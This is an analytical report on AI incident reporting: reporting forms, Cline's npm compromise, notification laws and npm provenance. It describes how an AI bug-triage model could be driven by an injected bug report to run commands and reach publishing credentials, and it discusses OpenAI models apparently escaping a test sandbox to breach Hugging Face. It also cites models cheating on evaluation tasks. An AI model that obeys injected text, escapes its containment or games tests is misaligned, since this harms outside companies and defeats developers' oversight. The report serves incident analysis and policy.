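*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's version. They collected 88 possible questions from four existing systems, including a database of AI incidents and a portal for product recalls, and kept 29. Only seven are mandatory: the title, description, how the AI system is related to the incident, who is submitting the report, supporting material, severity and type of harm. Larkfield could complete all seven without giving the date or version number, or saying what it had done about the fault.

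That makes sense for the OECD's purpose, because anyone can submit a report, including members of the public who don't know the version number, and governments want entries they can compare across countries. But it makes the framework a poor minimum standard for developers, who know the version number.

The guidance by Nelson and colleagues is for organisations handling their own security incidents. It gives recommendations but has no form to fill in, because NIST decided that the details of incident response change too often and vary too much for one fixed document. Its closest equivalent to a final report is an "after-action report", which covers the incident, the response and recovery, and the lessons learned.

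| | Perset and colleagues (OECD) | Nelson and colleagues (NIST) | Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Optional date | Part of the sequence of events | Required, with a mark for certainty |
| Detection | No field | No separate item in the after-action report | Required, with a mark for certainty |
| End | No field | When recovery meets criteria set in advance | Required; the return to normal functioning |
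| Software version | Optional | No separate item | Required for the model |
| Cause | Choice from a list of ways AI was involved | Underlying or systemic root causes | Suspected factors, from a list and in words |

The form by Sidhu and colleagues is the best of the three for a timeline. But its end date covers only the repair, so companies should add the date when the harm stopped.

Their other four principles mostly concern the burden on reporters and readers. Early reports should require only what someone can reasonably know at that point (the "pragmatic" principle), and should show uncertainty. Questions should be precise, and answers should be machine-readable. The pragmatic and machine-readable principles can conflict with the wish for detail. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 forms for reporting AI flaws and incidents, which had between 7 and 53 fields. People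 who submit reports wanted short forms, while recipients wanted enough information to act on. Most forms recorded only the model's name, though developers said they also needed the version, the location and whether the person had used a website, an API or another company's product.

Incident reports need more fields when they involve AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using other software. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* sorts causes into three groups: the system itself (such as its training), its context (such as a web page with hidden instructions) and errors in how the agent handled the task. It also recommends listing the tools the agent could use and their versions. Pustozerova and colleagues, who collected the views of 23 experts, add what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, who delegated the task and whose permissions the agent was using. They would also record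 how much freedom the designers intended the agent to have and how much it had in practice, as well as which tools were available and which it used. They suggest that these descriptions could also help when a developer's own agents go beyond their permitted environment.

The two proposals for agents differ on privacy. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* favours redacted logs and fairly full descriptions. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that standard reports use broad categories and avoid narrative text, because a detailed story can expose personal data or trade secrets. An attacker might also cause an incident to read the report. Categories are enough for counting incidents, but the category "deployment" alone would not let anyone reconstruct Larkfield's mistake. Their suggestion of different versions for the public, investigators and courts seems better than one level of detail for everyone.

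### Blameless reports and accountability

Many engineers write "blameless" reports, which describe the systems and decisions that let a mistake happen but don't name the person who made it. They do this because the engineer who made the mistake knows more about the incident than anyone else, and will be less forthcoming if the report may get them fired. Blaming one engineer also leaves in place the conditions that allowed the mistake, so another engineer could repeat it.

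Some people want someone held accountable for the failure, especially when it harmed people outside the company. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) examines reporting systems in nine American industries and concludes that learning from incidents and holding companies accountable often require opposite designs. A voluntary scheme will get few reports from companies that expect a fine for reporting. Systems that pursue both goals are therefore rare, and regulators may need a separate system for each.

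Aviation limits the risks of reporting incidents and helping investigators. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs the regulator's voluntary reporting scheme and can offer reporters anonymity and some protection from liability. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but has no regulatory power, so companies have less to fear from helping it. European aviation law makes reporting compulsory, but combines this with a "just culture" and requires the removal of identifying details. Pustozerova and colleagues cite it as evidence that a law can require reports without punishing the people who make them.

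These examples concern reports to authorities, so they support blameless company reports only by analogy. They suggest that an incident report is the wrong place to discipline an engineer. But a company can misuse the blameless style to protect itself. If an executive cancelled a safety check to meet a launch date, writing that "the process lacked a check" blames no one but is misleading, because it omits the executive's decision. The company can describe the decision, the reason for it and the role of the person who made it without naming that person. The company should still answer for the failure, and a senior person should sign the report and take responsibility for the promised changes.

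A blameless report can be specific. "Nobody had the job of reading the security inbox" accuses no individual and shows the company what to fix. "The message was overlooked" is just as polite but much less useful, because it leaves out the cause.

### Cline's unauthorised release

Cline, which makes an AI coding assistant, published a much fuller account of its incident than Anthropic did of the leak. On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen npm token, a credential for publishing packages, to release version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the package added only an instruction to install OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source AI agent, on the user's computer.

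The company's report covers most of the fields. It names the affected version and the products that were not affected, gives users commands for checking and cleaning their machines, describes several causes, and separates finished repairs from planned ones. It also contains facts that embarrass the company.

**The exposure window.** The unauthorised release appeared at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time. Cline wrote that by 11:23 it had published a corrected version, deprecated the bad one and revoked the token. Deprecating a version on npm warns anyone who installs it but leaves the file available. *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), a security advisory in the public database OSV, puts the deprecation at 11:30. If the advisory is right, the bad version had not yet been deprecated at 11:23.

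| End point | Pacific time | Time since release |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected version available | 11:23 | 7 hours 57 minutes |
| Version 2.3.0 deprecated | 11:30 | 8 hours 4 minutes |
| Stolen token revoked | No separate time | Unknown, probably about 8 hours |
| OpenClaw removed from a user's computer | Different for each user | Unknown |

Both figures that can be calculated round to Cline's "approximately 8 hours", so the seven-minute difference between them hardly matters here. The choice of end point does matter, because an ordinary installation delivered the corrected version from 11:23, but someone who specifically requested 2.3.0 would have received no warning until 11:30. The time of revocation also matters because the attacker could have published another version until then. Updating Cline did not remove OpenClaw, which users had to uninstall separately.

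The start of the exposure window is also debatable. Cline called the window "small" when discussing the impact, but elsewhere in the same report used "full exposure window" for the 58 days from 21 December to 17 February, when its publishing credentials were at risk. Both uses are reasonable, but a reader who sees only the first would underestimate how long an attacker might have had access.

Cline did not say how many people were affected. Likhith (2026), of the security company StepSecurity, reported about 4,000 downloads before the deprecation. A vendor's blog post used this figure in its headline, *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*, which goes beyond the evidence. The number of downloads can differ from the number of computers, and OpenClaw would not have been installed for npm users who block installation scripts. Cline could have written "about 4,000 downloads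 (known); number of computers with OpenClaw installed (unknown)".

The most useful claim in Cline's report is that every file except package.json was byte-identical to version 2.2.3. Anyone with both archives can check this by comparing the hash of each file, and a single mismatch would refute it. Checking was easier because Cline only deprecated the release, which leaves the archive on npm, whereas Anthropic had removed its own release. Cline wrote that the hash of the main program matched "exactly" but did not print the hash, which would have helped people whose only copy came from somewhere other than npm.

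The comparison proves that the attacker did not alter the program between those two versions. That means 2.3.0 was otherwise clean only if 2.2.3 was clean, which was uncertain because Cline's credentials had been at risk since December. To address this, Cline checked every npm release from the 58 days against the source code. That is the right check, but the build generates the main program, so the source contains no exact copy to compare it with. Someone has to rebuild the program from source and compare the result with the release, and Cline did not describe doing so.

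Cline also stated that "No malicious code was delivered". The added instruction was to install whichever version of OpenClaw was the latest at the time, so the claim depends on a package that Cline did not control. Outsiders could inspect the OpenClaw versions that were current during those eight hours. They could also compare the published versions of Cline's editor extension with its public source repository. GitHub's build records for those versions were good evidence in February, but they have probably expired since under GitHub's default retention limits.

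Outsiders could not check Cline's statement that nobody accessed user data. It is plausible, since the added instruction only installed OpenClaw, but Cline did not say what evidence it had examined.

The security researcher Adnan Khan had privately reported the underlying weakness to Cline on 1 January. Cline used an AI model to sort incoming bug reports, and an attacker could write a bug report that made the model run commands, then use that access to reach the publishing credentials. Cline admitted that nobody dealt with Khan's report for 39 days, until he went public on 9 February. It then removed the vulnerable automation within 30 minutes.

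The first repair took half an hour once someone started on it. The report should have explained the 39 days but does not. Perhaps nobody read the message, or someone read it and thought it unimportant. Cline's plan to start "active monitoring" of its security mailbox and GitHub's advisories suggests that nobody read it. Nelson and colleagues recommend monitoring outsiders' reports carefully and taking them seriously, and a failure to do so should count as a root cause. If Cline had repaired the weakness and properly replaced its credentials in early January, the February release would probably not have happened.

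On 9 February Cline also began replacing its credentials, but someone deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The team checked its work on an npm management page that did not list the exposed token and so showed no active tokens. The attacker used the exposed token eight days later.

Cline explained this part well, and readers at other companies could learn from it, but the report doesn't say when Cline learned that the token was still active. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* says that Cline discovered the mistake on 11 February and replaced the credentials again. Cline's report mentions no such discovery, and the token still worked on 17 February, which is hard to reconcile with the blog post's account unless the second replacement failed too. If Cline did know on the 11th, the failure was considerably worse. Including the date of discovery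 in the timeline would have settled the question.

Cline's report also leaves out the theft itself. It explains what an attacker "could" do with the weakness, then moves to the day a third party used the token, without saying when the third party stole it or what evidence connected the theft to that weakness. Cline's explanation is very probably right, and *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, by a security researcher, concludes that the attacker had found and adapted Khan's test before Khan published it. But Cline should have marked the route as estimated or cited the logs. It reported what an attacker could do but not what the attacker did, which is the distinction Pustozerova and colleagues draw between the tools an agent has and the tools it uses.

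The advisory rates the incident's severity as low. The same researcher objected that "This is as high as it gets" and asked why Cline was calling a breach an "unauthorized publication". The database seems inconsistent, since a second entry for the same release is titled *Malicious code in cline (npm)* (2026) but describes OpenClaw as non-malicious.

The two sides are rating different things, the harm done and the harm that was possible. The actual harm was apparently small because the attacker installed a legitimate program, but the same token could have delivered a program that stole passwords from thousands of programmers. One rating cannot cover both, so the report should give the actual harm and the plausible worst case separately. Cline partly did this when it called the impact low but the theft of its credentials serious.

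### Common faults

An explanation that stops at "human error" is easy to recognise, because the cause section ends with a person and the remedy is usually training or a reminder to be careful. A useful test is whether another competent person could make the same mistake tomorrow. The OECD framework includes "human error" among its answers, but reporters can choose others as well. Nelson and colleagues look for "underlying or systemic" causes. After a Cline employee deleted the wrong token, the company explained why the check had failed, and it now requires staff to test whether the old credential still works. In its first statement on its leak, Anthropic attributed the leak to human error without explaining what had led to the error.

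If a timeline omits the detection time, readers see only a gap between the start of an incident and its repair. Cline's timeline for 17 February lists the release at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time and the correction at 11:23, with nothing in between. Likhith reported that StepSecurity's monitoring had flagged the release at 11:40 UTC, which is 3:40 a.m. Pacific, 14 minutes after the release and 7 hours 43 minutes before the correction. If people downloaded the package at a steady rate, only about 120 of the 4,000 downloads had happened by then. Without the time zones, the detection would appear to come ten minutes after the deprecation at 11:30.

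It is unclear when StepSecurity's warning reached Cline. The company may have known before dawn and taken seven hours to respond, or it may have found out at 11:00 and responded within minutes. In the first case it needs someone on call at night, and in the second an alarm for releases it did not make, but its list of changes includes neither.

Companies often describe fixes without dates in the present continuous, as in "we are working with" or "we are re-evaluating". Cline listed five completed changes and three in progress. Outsiders can check some of the completed ones, such as the removal of the AI bug-sorting from its public repository. The three in progress are a formal process for handling vulnerability reports, an audit by outside security firms and a review of automated credentials. None has an owner or a deadline, so a reader in December 2026 cannot tell from the report whether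 Cline is late. Nelson and colleagues recommend tracking the status and expected time frame of every assigned action, so a well-run company already has the dates and only needs to publish them. Cline could have written that its head of security would publish the process for handling vulnerability reports by 31 March, and that from then on a person would reply to every report within two working days.

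## Deciding which authorities must be told, and when

Cline decided what to put in its postmortem and when to publish it. But when a law requires a company to notify an authority, the law sets the recipient, the deadline and at least some of the contents, and the deadline can fall before anyone knows the cause. For each law, the company has to establish whether it is covered, whether the event triggers a duty to notify, when the notification period began, what the notice must contain, who may read it and what the penalty is for not sending it.

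### Which companies the laws cover

Three US states have laws on incidents at companies that build the most powerful AI models, but as of December 2026 only California's is in force. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, both take effect on 1 January 2027. Some of the Illinois duties, such as annual audits, start in 2028, but the act sets no later date for incident reporting.

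All three apply to a "frontier developer", a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. All frontier developers must report incidents, but the penalties apply only to large ones.

None of these laws applies to Larkfield, the fictional maker of a coding assistant, if it buys its model from another company, no matter how serious the incident is. Many real makers of AI products are in the same position.

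The EU's AI Act has two reporting duties. The first covers providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It applies to almost nothing yet, because an amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The second covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when a model's training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. A voluntary code of practice sets out how providers can comply.

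The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is the law most likely to cover Larkfield. It applies to "products with digital elements" sold in the EU, which include software that users install. It mostly doesn't cover purely hosted services, but servers that an installed product needs to work count as part of the product. The reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026, including for products already on sale by then.

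In the United States, a rule the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023 applies to companies with listed shares, such as Microsoft and Alphabet, but generally not to privately held developers.

Laws on personal data also apply, whether or not the incident involved AI. Under the EU's data protection regulation, a company normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach of personal data.

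### Which events trigger a duty

The three state laws define a "critical safety incident" in the same way, as any of four events:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, which causes death or bodily injury.
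4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in the company's share price doesn't count as damage.

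These laws would therefore not require a developer to report the theft of a frontier model's weights unless someone was hurt. California's SB 53 also contains a broader definition of the same term, which counts theft of the weights if it leads to property damage, but that definition helps determine which employees have whistleblower protection.

In the EU AI Act, "serious incident" covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The code of practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches involving a signatory's model.

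The Cyber Resilience Act requires a manufacturer to report any vulnerability in its product that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe incident affecting the product's security. An incident is severe if it harms, or is capable of harming, the product's ability to protect important data or functions. It is also severe if it leads, or is capable of leading, to malicious code in the product or on a user's systems.

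Under the SEC's rule, a company must report a cybersecurity incident once it judges the incident material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Accidents can qualify, because the SEC explained when it adopted the rule that an accidental exposure is also an "unauthorized occurrence". A company must therefore assess whether a leak is material even if human error caused it.

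### Deadlines and penalties

| Law | Applies from | Clock starts | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Discovery of the incident | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | A determination, or facts sufficient for a reasonable belief | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | Facts sufficient for a reasonable belief | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million (engrossed bill) |
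| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025 | Under the code, awareness that the model was involved | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | Awareness of the incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Set by member states |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | 11 September 2026 | Awareness of the incident | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
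| SEC rule | December 2023 | Decision that the incident is material | 4 business days | No fixed amount |

The Illinois penalties come from the General Assembly's engrossed bill, the version that the first chamber passed. All three states also require developers to tell the appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

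Suppose a company covered by all these laws learns on the afternoon of Friday 6 November 2026 that an attacker has published a tampered version of its software. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, it must send an early warning by Saturday afternoon and a fuller notification by Monday afternoon. If it sends the notification on Monday, its final report is due by 9 December. If it also decides on the Friday that the incident is material, it must file with the SEC by Friday 13 November, since the US public holiday on the 11th doesn't count toward the deadline. California's deadline, if the event qualified, would be 21 November. The European deadlines include weekends, so someone who knows the deadlines and has the authority to send the notice has to be on duty then.

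When a reporting deadline starts can matter more than how long it is. California's clock starts when the developer discovers the incident, but SB 53 doesn't define discovery. A company that noticed an odd event on Monday might argue that it didn't discover the incident until Thursday, when it concluded that the event qualified. That argument is harder to make in New York and Illinois, where the clock starts once the company has facts that would justify a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, even if its lawyers are still deliberating. The SEC rule has a similar weakness to California's, because the company chooses when to decide that an incident is material, though it must do so without unreasonable delay.

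These deadlines put little pressure on a company that hasn't noticed the problem. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face had stopped the July 2026 breach of its systems days before OpenAI connected the breach to its own testing. A company with poor monitoring gets a later deadline. Its records should therefore show separately when someone first suspected an incident, when someone confirmed it and when someone decided it was reportable.

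The American penalties are small for the companies that face them. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a "large" developer, since that label requires at least $500 million in revenue. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the European maximum for general-purpose models is $300 million, 300 times California's. However, the Cyber Resilience Act's fines apply only from 11 December 2027, so breaches of its reporting duties can't be fined under that Act for the first 15 months.

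A company can also pay more for a misleading notice than for a late one. In 2024 the technology company Unisys agreed to pay the SEC $4 million after describing cybersecurity risks to investors as hypothetical when it knew it had suffered intrusions. SB 53 similarly prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. The prohibition covers public postmortems as well as notices.

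### What the notice contains and who may read it

A notice under the state laws can be very short. The reporting form has four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of the model. The form doesn't require the cause, the model's version, the time of detection or the number of people affected. A developer that learns more later "may" file an amended report but doesn't have to, so it could comply fully without ever telling the state why the incident happened.

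New York could require more without a new law. Under the RAISE Act, the office that receives the reports can make rules, including rules that require information about what happens after an incident. That office has already opened registration for large developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

The European notices contain more information. Under the code of practice, the first report gives the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. Signatories then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving it. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the final report on a severe incident must also give the likely root cause or type of threat, along with the measures taken.

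| Law | Recipient | Who else may see it |
|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | Legislature, Governor, federal government, state agencies |
| New York | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Other governmental entities |
| Illinois | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | Legislature, Governor, federal government, state agencies |
| EU AI Act | The Commission's AI Office for general-purpose models; national authorities for high-risk systems | Other authorities, under confidentiality rules |
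| Cyber Resilience Act | A national incident response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA | Other national response teams |
| SEC rule | SEC | Everyone |

The SEC filing is the only one in the table that goes straight to the public. It must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact, but can leave out technical details that would hinder the response. The Cyber Resilience Act also requires manufacturers to inform affected users directly, separately from the notice to authorities.

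The states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, so a journalist can't obtain one by request. California says that publishing these reports could endanger the public or hinder the response to an incident. Its portal, described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, accepts confidential reports from members of the public as well as from developers. The agency must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. A company that discovers that someone else's model has broken into its systems could therefore file its own report, but with no guarantee that anyone would read it.

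Sharing between states is less developed. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes sharing reports securely through an existing platform for financial regulators.

### Three test events

Almost every law in this section could apply to a large frontier developer that has signed the code of practice, sells installable software in the EU and has shares listed in the United States. Which authorities it must tell, and when, depends on the event.

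| Law | Source code published by mistake | Tampered package | Internal test breaches another company |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | No | No | Disputed |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Probably not | Only if the company's model was involved | Probably, within 5 days under the code |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No duty yet | No duty yet | No duty yet |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Only if it weakens the product's security | Yes, starting at 24 hours | Probably not |
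| SEC rule | If material | If material | If material |

**Source code published by mistake.** This resembles Anthropic's leak of the source for Claude Code. It triggers none of the state laws because no model did anything and nobody was hurt. Whether the Cyber Resilience Act requires a report is less clear. Publishing code doesn't in itself make a product less able to protect its users' data, but the company would have to report the leak if the file contained a working password or if attackers began to exploit a flaw in the code. Under SEC rules, the leak would count as a cybersecurity incident, and the company would have to decide whether investors would care that competitors could read its code.

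**Tampered package.** The Cyber Resilience Act fits this event best. Cline's unauthorised release came seven months before the Act's duties began, but it shows how the wording would apply. Cline maintained that nobody had delivered malicious code, since the added instruction installed a legitimate program. The incident would still count as severe under the Act, because it only has to be "capable of" leading to malicious code, and an attacker who can publish a company's package can put anything in it.

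Even if the attacker takes over thousands of computers, the state laws cover this event only if it fits one of the four categories. Under the code of practice, whether the company must report the breach depends on how the attacker got in. If the attacker manipulated the company's own model to reach its publishing credentials, the model's involvement might make the breach reportable.

**If a signatory's model breaches another company during an internal test**, the code of practice gives the signatory five days to report the breach after learning that its model was involved. The code counts a cyberattack involving a signatory's model as a serious cybersecurity breach, and covers the model's whole life. A company could still argue that the AI Act itself doesn't list cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, or that the Act doesn't cover a model the company hasn't yet placed on the market.

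The Cyber Resilience Act concerns the security of the developer's own products, so breaking into someone else's systems probably doesn't trigger it. The SEC rule is similarly limited to threats to the listed company's own systems and information, though a model that gets past its developer's restrictions may well threaten those too. The breached company may have duties of its own, especially if the intruder reached personal data.

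### Whether the Hugging Face breach was reportable

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had gone beyond their test environment during an internal evaluation and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that the state laws may not have required OpenAI to report this to anyone. Of the three laws they discuss, only California's was in force at the time. Because the definitions are identical, their argument likely also applies to a similar event under the New York and Illinois laws in 2027.

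They begin by setting aside the first three categories, which all require actual harm, and that seems right. The second comes closest to applying, because the definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks and evading the developer's control. But that risk materialises only if more than 50 people die or are seriously injured, or property damage exceeds $1 billion, and neither happened.

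That leaves the fourth category, in which every element has to be present.

The **frontier model** element is probably met. The duty to report incidents already covers both released and unreleased models, although Arnold and Llerena want transparency laws to shift their focus from the former to the latter. The definition of a frontier model depends on the computing power used in training, and the reporting form has an item for internal use.

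**Deceptive techniques against the developer.** The models got past OpenAI's restrictions, but that isn't necessarily deception. Arnold and Llerena point out that the models may just have used every available means to complete the task, and that the public doesn't know whether they tried to hide what they were doing. Deceiving Hugging Face wouldn't count, because the definition requires deception of the developer. OpenAI's logs might settle the question if they show a model concealing its actions from OpenAI's monitoring.

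Arnold and Llerena treat subverting controls or monitoring as part of the deception element, but it is worth separating because it is much easier to establish. OpenAI meant to keep the models contained, but they did not stay confined.

**Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.** SB 53 excludes only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. KQED reports that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the text is narrower than that. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and Arnold and Llerena conclude that this element is arguably met because the test wasn't designed to produce an attack on a real company. Theirs is the better reading. OpenAI could reply that testing hacking with the usual safeguards off invites a model to get around controls, but inviting it to attack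 a practice target is different from inviting it to attack the evaluator.

Arnold and Llerena consider **materially increased catastrophic risk** the hardest element to satisfy, because the financial harm was limited, nobody was physically injured, and most improvements in a model's abilities increase risk to some extent. Their emphasis on the small harm is less convincing than the rest of their argument, because the fourth category is the only one that doesn't require harm. An incident can demonstrate a risk without causing damage, as a near miss between two aircraft does.

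A stronger objection to reporting is that the law sets no baseline for measuring the increase in risk. If OpenAI had already concluded that the models could carry out such an attack, it could argue that the breach demonstrated nothing new. Under that argument, a developer that had underestimated its model would have more reason to report than one that had predicted the danger and failed to contain it.

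The duty applies only if every element is met, so moderate doubt about each element becomes serious doubt about the whole. Suppose a lawyer gave deception a 60% chance of being met, the evaluation element 80% and increased risk 40%. If these were independent, the chance that all three were met would be about 19%. The numbers are invented and the elements are probably related, but the calculation shows why Arnold and Llerena can concede something on every element and still doubt that the duty applied. IAPS, a policy research institute, also judges in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that the breach likely fell below the thresholds of all three laws.

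The claim that OpenAI may not have had to report is therefore sound, but outsiders can't be certain that it had no duty, because the deception element depends on evidence that only the company has. A developer in that position would be wise to file anyway, since the notice is short and confidential and the deadline may pass before the evidence is complete.

Arnold and Llerena think this requires a company to determine whether a model was deceptive or a risk has grown before it knows whether it must report, even though authorities need the report to find that out. Under their proposal, deception or loss of control could trigger a report, but neither would be necessary. Information likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as an unexpected event or a security failure, could also trigger one.

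They would also let agencies define the details by regulation and investigate serious events. They list several unanswered questions, including how OpenAI detected the breach, how long detection took, whether similar incidents had happened before, and what safeguards would be in place when testing resumed. The four-item notice wouldn't have included the answers even if the state laws had applied.

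### The case for narrow triggers

A broad reporting trigger could produce more reports than an agency can handle. Arnold and Llerena themselves cite the evaluator METR's finding that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If developers had to report every such attempt, the important reports would be hard to find, and a small state office might stop reading reports carefully.

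A developer that tests its models aggressively will see more bad behaviour than one that barely tests, so a law that required developers to report every test failure would penalise thorough testing and give both a reason to test less. The exclusion for evaluations designed to elicit deception protects this work. Short deadlines can also pull engineers away from stopping an incident, because the people who know enough to write the notice are often the ones responding to it.

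Legislators may also need to narrow a reporting bill to get it signed, since a vetoed bill produces no reports. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill more demanding than SB 53. A California State Assembly committee described an earlier draft of SB 53 as narrower than the vetoed bill and "light-touch". Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told KQED that he wanted a meaningful law that Newsom would sign.

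These are good reasons to exclude routine cheating inside a test, but weaker reasons to exclude an event like the Hugging Face breach, which harmed an outside company and is presumably rare. To reduce the burden of reporting, Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could report less urgent events periodically, in anonymised and combined form, and send only a simple notice when a full report would interfere with the response.

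A reporting trigger can be narrow and still easy to apply if it depends on something observable. For example, a legislature could require a report whenever a developer's model gains unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. That rule would cover far fewer events than one triggered by "deception", and nobody would have to decide what the model intended.

California may change its approach. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that Newsom ordered state agencies in September 2026 to recommend expanded incident reporting, among other things. The recommendations were due on 16 November, and two days later the state announced its next steps in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). A recommendation doesn't change the definition in SB 53, and Moses notes that new California laws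 usually take effect the following January.

### What a confidential notice leaves unchecked

According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the breach. By the grades used for Larkfield, this claim is not testable from outside. The statement doesn't identify the authorities, and if one of them was California's Office of Emergency Services, the public has no right to see the report. Readers can't tell what OpenAI told the authorities, including whether it called the event a critical safety incident.

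The agency may not be able to check much either. A short statement contains few claims to test, and the evidence remains on the developer's computers. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review each report, but the section on reporting gives it no power to demand logs or question engineers. The office can receive a report without confirming it, so a company that writes "we have notified the authorities" shouldn't imply that they agree with its account.

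A confidential notice can still make a company more careful, because the Attorney General could compare it with the company's public statements. A contradiction might be evidence that one of them was misleading. This depends on an official having both the notice and the statements, and a reason to compare them.

The company can easily make its notice more useful to outsiders. Exemptions from public-records laws limit what people can obtain from the agency, but they don't prevent the company from publishing its own notice with sensitive details removed. If even that is too revealing, the company can name the agency, the law and the filing date. It can also publish the notice's hash on the day it files. If the full text becomes public later, anyone can use the hash to confirm that the company hasn't changed it. This check wouldn't work on a redacted copy, which would have a different hash.

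The states' annual reports will reveal less than this. California's are due to begin in January 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. All of them will combine and anonymise the incidents. If California's first report includes no incidents, readers won't know whether nothing serious happened, whether serious events fell outside the definition or whether a developer failed to report one.

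## Proving where a release was built and from what source

Many incident reports depend on the claim that a published file came from the company's own source code and build service. The public can often check this claim, and the usual evidence is a provenance attestation, which developers have been able to publish alongside npm packages since 2023.

GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* explains that npm added provenance because users had no reliable way to connect the package they installed to the project's public source code. Many packages linked to a repository, but npm hadn't verified the links, and the links didn't point to a particular commit. Attackers seldom needed to alter the source code. More often they stole a developer's credentials and published a malicious package directly, as Cline's attacker did in February 2026.

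### How a build service signs a release

Suppose Larkfield releases version 3.5.0 from a public GitHub repository. GitHub's build service follows a workflow, a file in the repository that lists the release steps. *Details on npm provenance* describes what happens next.

1. The build requests an identity token from GitHub. This is a short-lived signed message that identifies the repository and workflow the build belongs to.
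2. The signing software creates a temporary pair of keys, a private one for signing and a public one for checking the signature. It sends the public key, the token and proof that it holds the private key to Fulcio, which issues certificates for Sigstore, a set of public tools for signing software.
3. Fulcio checks the token and returns a certificate that ties the public key to that build. The certificate is valid for ten minutes.
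4. The software signs a statement that gives the package's hash, the source commit and the workflow. It enters the signed statement in Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, and deletes the keys.
5. npm receives the package, the statement and the certificate, and checks them before accepting the release.

Under older arrangements, a developer kept one signing key for years, and anyone who stole it could sign whatever they liked. Nobody at Larkfield holds a long-lived key that could be stolen. The signing certificate is valid for only ten minutes, and an entry in Rekor, the transparency log, shows that the signing took place within that time. Because Rekor is public and append-only, Larkfield can't quietly replace the statement after an incident.

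During the build, npm's own software writes the statement, so someone who controls the build's settings could make it name a different commit. Fulcio issues the certificate outside the build, so npm compares the statement with the certificate and refuses the release if they conflict. It also checks that the build ran on a cloud service from a public repository, and that the package's name, version and hash match the statement. If these checks pass, npm signs its own "publish attestation".

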